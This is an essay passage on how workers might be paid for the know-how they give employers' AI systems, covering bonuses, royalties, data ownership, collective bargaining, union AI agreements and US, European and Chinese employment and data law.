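Suppose the insurer promises an adjuster $50,000 once she has taught its system to decide leak claims. The insurer can avoid paying by continuing to send 2 percent of those claims to a person and saying that the system isn't finished. Or it can agree that the system is finished but credit her eleven colleagues, the old files, or a better model that the developer released that month. She can't see the training data, so she has no way to dispute this.

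The insurer's engineers could retrain the system without the adjuster's pages and compare the results. But if a colleague wrote down the same rule, removing only the adjuster's pages would change nothing, and she would appear to have contributed nothing. Testing the colleague's pages would give the same result. The insurer could then refuse to pay either of them, although it needed at least one of them to get the rule.

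A better contract would pay adjusters regardless of who taught the system. The insurer could promise $50,000 to every adjuster whose job ends within five years for any reason except misconduct, and deposit the money with a third party. If losing her job would cost an adjuster $50,000, the payment cancels the loss, and she has no reason to hold back knowledge, whether she is pivotal or one of twelve people explaining the same thing. She also has no particular reason to write a good page, so the insurer might still have to deal with shirking.

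The cost may be too high, though. Paying all twelve adjusters would take $600,000, while the unrecorded exceptions for leaks were worth $80,000 a year in the earlier example. If only two adjusters know the exceptions, paying just them would take $100,000, which the insurer would recover in about fifteen months. But the insurer doesn't know which two they are, and once it makes the offer, all twelve have a reason to say they know the exceptions.

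### Royalties and data dividends

A royalty would pay the worker for as long as the employer used what she had taught its AI. The idea was first proposed for users of online services. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, an economics paper, argued that companies treat people's data as capital they can collect for free, and that treating it partly as labour would spread the gains more equally and give people a reason to supply data. Caixin reports that some experts in China want "data dividends" that would give workers part of the value of the skills companies extract from them.

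A royalty has the same problem of proof as a completion bonus, but the problem lasts for years. The insurer might replace its first system with a second one trained on the first one's decisions. The second system would apply the adjuster's two-week deadline for reporting hidden leaks even though nobody had given it her page. To keep paying her, the insurer would have to trace the rule through every later version, and it would save money by failing to do so.

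*AI and Captured Capital* proposes a fund that would not require tracing anything. Workers could license their data to firms, and firms that used such data to automate would pay into the fund, which would provide a guaranteed income. This would spread the gains widely, including to people whose jobs disappeared because of someone else's data. But it would do less to stop workers from holding back knowledge. If the adjuster gets the same guaranteed income whether she keeps her job or loses it, losing the job still costs her a salary, though she might worry less because she would have something to live on.

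### Who owns an employee's know-how

Workers can sell their data only if they own it, and under ordinary employment law they mostly don't. Cullen and colleagues write that US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over data they generate at work, so employers can largely set the terms through job contracts. Under copyright law's "work for hire" rule, the employer owns materials an employee produces as part of the job, so the insurer owns the adjuster's written procedure.

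American and English courts have long allowed people who change jobs to use the general skill and experience they have gained, but not their old employer's trade secrets. The adjuster can read water stains for another insurer, but she might get into trouble for giving it a list of her old employer's confidential exceptions. Her employer can usually order her to write a procedure and discipline her if she refuses, but it can't easily enforce an order to write down a rule it has never heard of.

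Training an AI system makes it harder to separate the skill from the records. If the insurer owns thousands of photographs with her decisions attached, it can use them to reproduce an ability that it never owned. China Services Info reports a similar debate in China, where law professor Zhang Linghan distinguishes work data, which a company may legally own, from the broader capabilities an employee builds over years. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University says companies and employees should settle the ownership of AI skills by contract. The terms would then depend largely on bargaining power, and few applicants can change an employment contract.

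### Selling data separately or together

Cullen and colleagues compare three changes to these rules. The first bans employers from using work data to develop AI. The second lets each worker decide whether to sell her own data. Under the third, workers collectively own the data and bargain over it.

Suppose two adjusters have records that would teach the system the same thing, so either set alone would bring the insurer the full gain of $10. A ban on using the records would prevent that gain. If each adjuster owns her own records, in the model the insurer pays her for what her data adds to everyone else's. Neither set adds anything to the other, so the adjusters get nothing and the insurer keeps the $10. If they bargain jointly and have as much bargaining power as the insurer, they get $5 between them, because the insurer has no records without an agreement.

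Selling separately can also lower wages. The next table applies Cullen and colleagues' model to the earlier example of an insurer with several equally skilled adjusters, who can each produce $100,000 per period for two periods. It compares a system that can do 60 percent of an adjuster's work with one that can do 120 percent. The figures are totals over both periods, in thousands of dollars per adjuster.

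| Rule | Adjuster, 60% system | Insurer, 60% system | Adjuster, 120% system | Insurer, 120% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using the data | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Each adjuster owns her data | 70 | 130 | 50 | 170 |
| Adjusters own the data together | 100 | 100 | 110 | 110 |

In the second row, nobody withholds knowledge, because an adjuster's data can only raise the price she gets. But her colleagues' data gives the insurer a system to fall back on, which lowers her wage in the second period to $20,000, or to nothing if the system is better than she is. Joint ownership prevents this. It does no better than a ban when the system is the weaker one, which adds nothing to output, but it lets both sides gain from the stronger one.

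With the 60 percent system, all three rules leave both sides better off than in the earlier example, where the insurer owned the data and the adjusters withheld half of what they knew. Each adjuster ended up with $58,000 in that example, and the insurer with $88,000. So even an insurer that cared only about profit could prefer to give up ownership of the data if it expected that much withholding.

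It would like individual ownership best, and the workers in the survey also preferred it. The 2025 draft says that about 70 percent of informed workers favoured it, although a chart in the same draft puts the figure at 64 percent, with 46 percent each for collective ownership and a ban. But only just under 10 percent would have taken a pay cut of at least a tenth to get it, compared with 8 percent for collective ownership. Workers may have liked the idea of setting their own price without considering that their colleagues would be setting theirs too.

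### Conflicts among workers and rival sources of data

The case for joint ownership depends on the union acting as one person. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out conflict within the union, which could be serious because some members' data is worth far more than others'. An adjuster who is the only one to know the exceptions for leaks will want a larger share than colleagues who know only the routine cases, but they can outvote her. Members may also disagree because those about to retire want cash now and younger ones want to keep their jobs.

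Equal shares also give each member little reason to put effort into sharing knowledge. In the model this doesn't matter, because hiding knowledge takes effort and sharing it takes none. But if a rule is worth $2,400 to the insurer and the twelve adjusters split half of that equally, the adjuster who knows the rule receives only $100. She may not bother to write it up properly if doing so would take up her weekend.

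Rival sources of data are a greater threat. In the $10 example, if the insurer could buy equally good records from a data company for $2, it would make $8 without its own adjusters. An agreement with the adjusters would then be worth only $2 more to share, and they would get $1 of that between them. Old claims files can weaken the adjusters' position in the same way, unless the agreement covers data that the insurer has already collected. The survey's version of a ban also allowed developers to hire people specifically to produce training data, so the adjusters would have to compete with those hired experts.

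One response is to bargain across a whole industry. Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership is sometimes not enough and that sectoral bargaining can help. An agreement covering every insurer would stop one company's adjusters from undercutting another's, but it might not stop retired adjusters or adjusters in another country from selling what they know.

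Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want journalists, researchers and other producers of information to negotiate jointly with AI companies. Competition law is an obstacle for hired experts in the United States. It exempts employees who bargain through a union, but independent contractors who agree on a price may be fixing prices illegally. Truth on the Market's *Cartels With Benefits* (2026) opposes extending the exemption. It asks who would represent contractors with different interests, and what would happen to those who prefer to negotiate alone. A lawyer who trains AI for extra income and a copywriter who needs the work to pay her rent would probably disagree about when to refuse it.

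### What unions have won

Unions have won many promises about AI, but the clearest examples concern layoffs, consent and consultation more than payment for training data. The DAIR Institute's *Contract Language* describes an inventory by Lisa Kresge of the UC Berkeley Labor Center that contains technology provisions from more than 175 agreements, drawn from a review of over 500 contracts. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026 with a research arm of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, reports that unions have won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement.

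The protection a job guarantee offers depends heavily on its wording, as a 2026 memorandum at Eastern Illinois University shows. The memorandum, as quoted by the American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026), bars the university from eliminating union-represented positions through layoffs "as a direct result" of using generative AI. If a lecturer trusts this guarantee, she has much less reason to keep her teaching methods out of an AI system. But the university could still lay her off and blame its budget or falling enrolment. She would then have to prove what caused the layoff, much as the adjuster would have to prove what completed the system.

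Actors have bargained over the recordings themselves. Cullen and colleagues cite 2023 contract language in which the Screen Actors Guild barred studios from training AI avatars on film recordings without consent. An actor can therefore charge for her consent, and her data is harder to replace than most because recordings of other people won't reproduce her face. An extra in a crowd scene is easier to replace and may be in the same position as the two adjusters.

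The largest recent agreement relies more on consultation. Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care company, negotiated in 2025 with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents 62,000 nurses, technicians and others. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes a system in which workers have a say at every stage, from choosing which problems AI should solve to designing the tools. The two sides' agreement text, *AI and Technology* (2025), commits them to telling workers in good time about technology that affects their roles. After almost eleven months of bargaining, union members had ratified 52 local contracts by April 2026 (Kaiser Permanente, 2026).

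A nurse who helps choose what a system is for can steer it towards paperwork she would like to lose. This weakens the second premise of the argument for holding back, that sharing will lower her income. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026), a study of the negotiations, also found that front-line workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew personally reassured them. An employer without Lincoln's seventy-year record may therefore be able to gain some credibility through people its staff already trust. But workers can be receptive to a tool and still hold back knowledge from it, and nobody has yet measured whether Kaiser's staff hold back less than others.

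Other employers have been less willing. In October 2026, two Ontario public-sector unions were seeking AI protections in contract talks, and an arbitration ruling showed that employers were resisting them, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

A promise not to train on certain data is also hard to check from outside. The AFT's model contract includes a right to audit generative AI systems, which could let a union look for its members' records in the training data. An audit would be less useful if the system had learned from another system's answers.

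### Laws on worker data and dismissal

American law mostly deals with notice and access. Since 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor employees' email, calls or internet use to tell new staff in writing. The notice needn't mention AI training. The experiments suggest that some people would become less willing to share if it did. Many states' privacy laws exclude employment data, but since 2023 California's has given employees of larger businesses the right, with exceptions, to see, correct and delete their personal information. Deleting a recording doesn't necessarily remove what a system has already learned from it.

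Federal bills have gone further but have not become law. The Stop Spying Bosses Act, which senators introduced in 2023, would have made employers disclose what they collect about workers and how they use it, but it expired when that Congress ended. The Economic Policy Institute wants Congress to pass the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form unions and bargain. Neither bill would by itself make an employer pay for training data.

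European employees have more power to stop a recording before it starts. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a legal basis for using personal data and can't freely reuse it for an incompatible purpose. Regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to an employer's request, so a signed consent form may not count as a legal basis. Larger employers also have to inform and consult staff representatives about decisions likely to change work substantially. Consultation doesn't give those representatives a veto, but in Germany an employer generally needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, or a ruling from a conciliation committee before it introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. Privacy law and worker protections of this kind kept Meta from running its recording programme in Europe.

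European data protection law protects information about a worker better than it protects her know-how. A video of an insurance adjuster at her desk is personal data. But if she writes down the insurer's two-week deadline for hidden leaks, the law probably gives her no claim to what she wrote, because it is a fact about the insurer.

Caixin reports that Chinese courts have started to rule that an AI upgrade doesn't automatically justify changing a worker's employment without her agreement. Where such rulings hold, an employer can't dismiss her just because a system has learned her job. This weakens the employer's threat to do without her when they bargain over pay, so she has less to lose by teaching the system. The employer bears more of the cost of change and may respond by hiring fewer people.

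Chinese law also restricts how companies use employees' data. According to Caixin, companies may process employees' personal information only when this is necessary for managing staff, and an AI-generated voice or style that people recognise as a particular person's may infringe that person's rights. But workers have great difficulty proving that a company used their data to train a model, which is harder to show than a dismissal, and lawsuits are slow and expensive.
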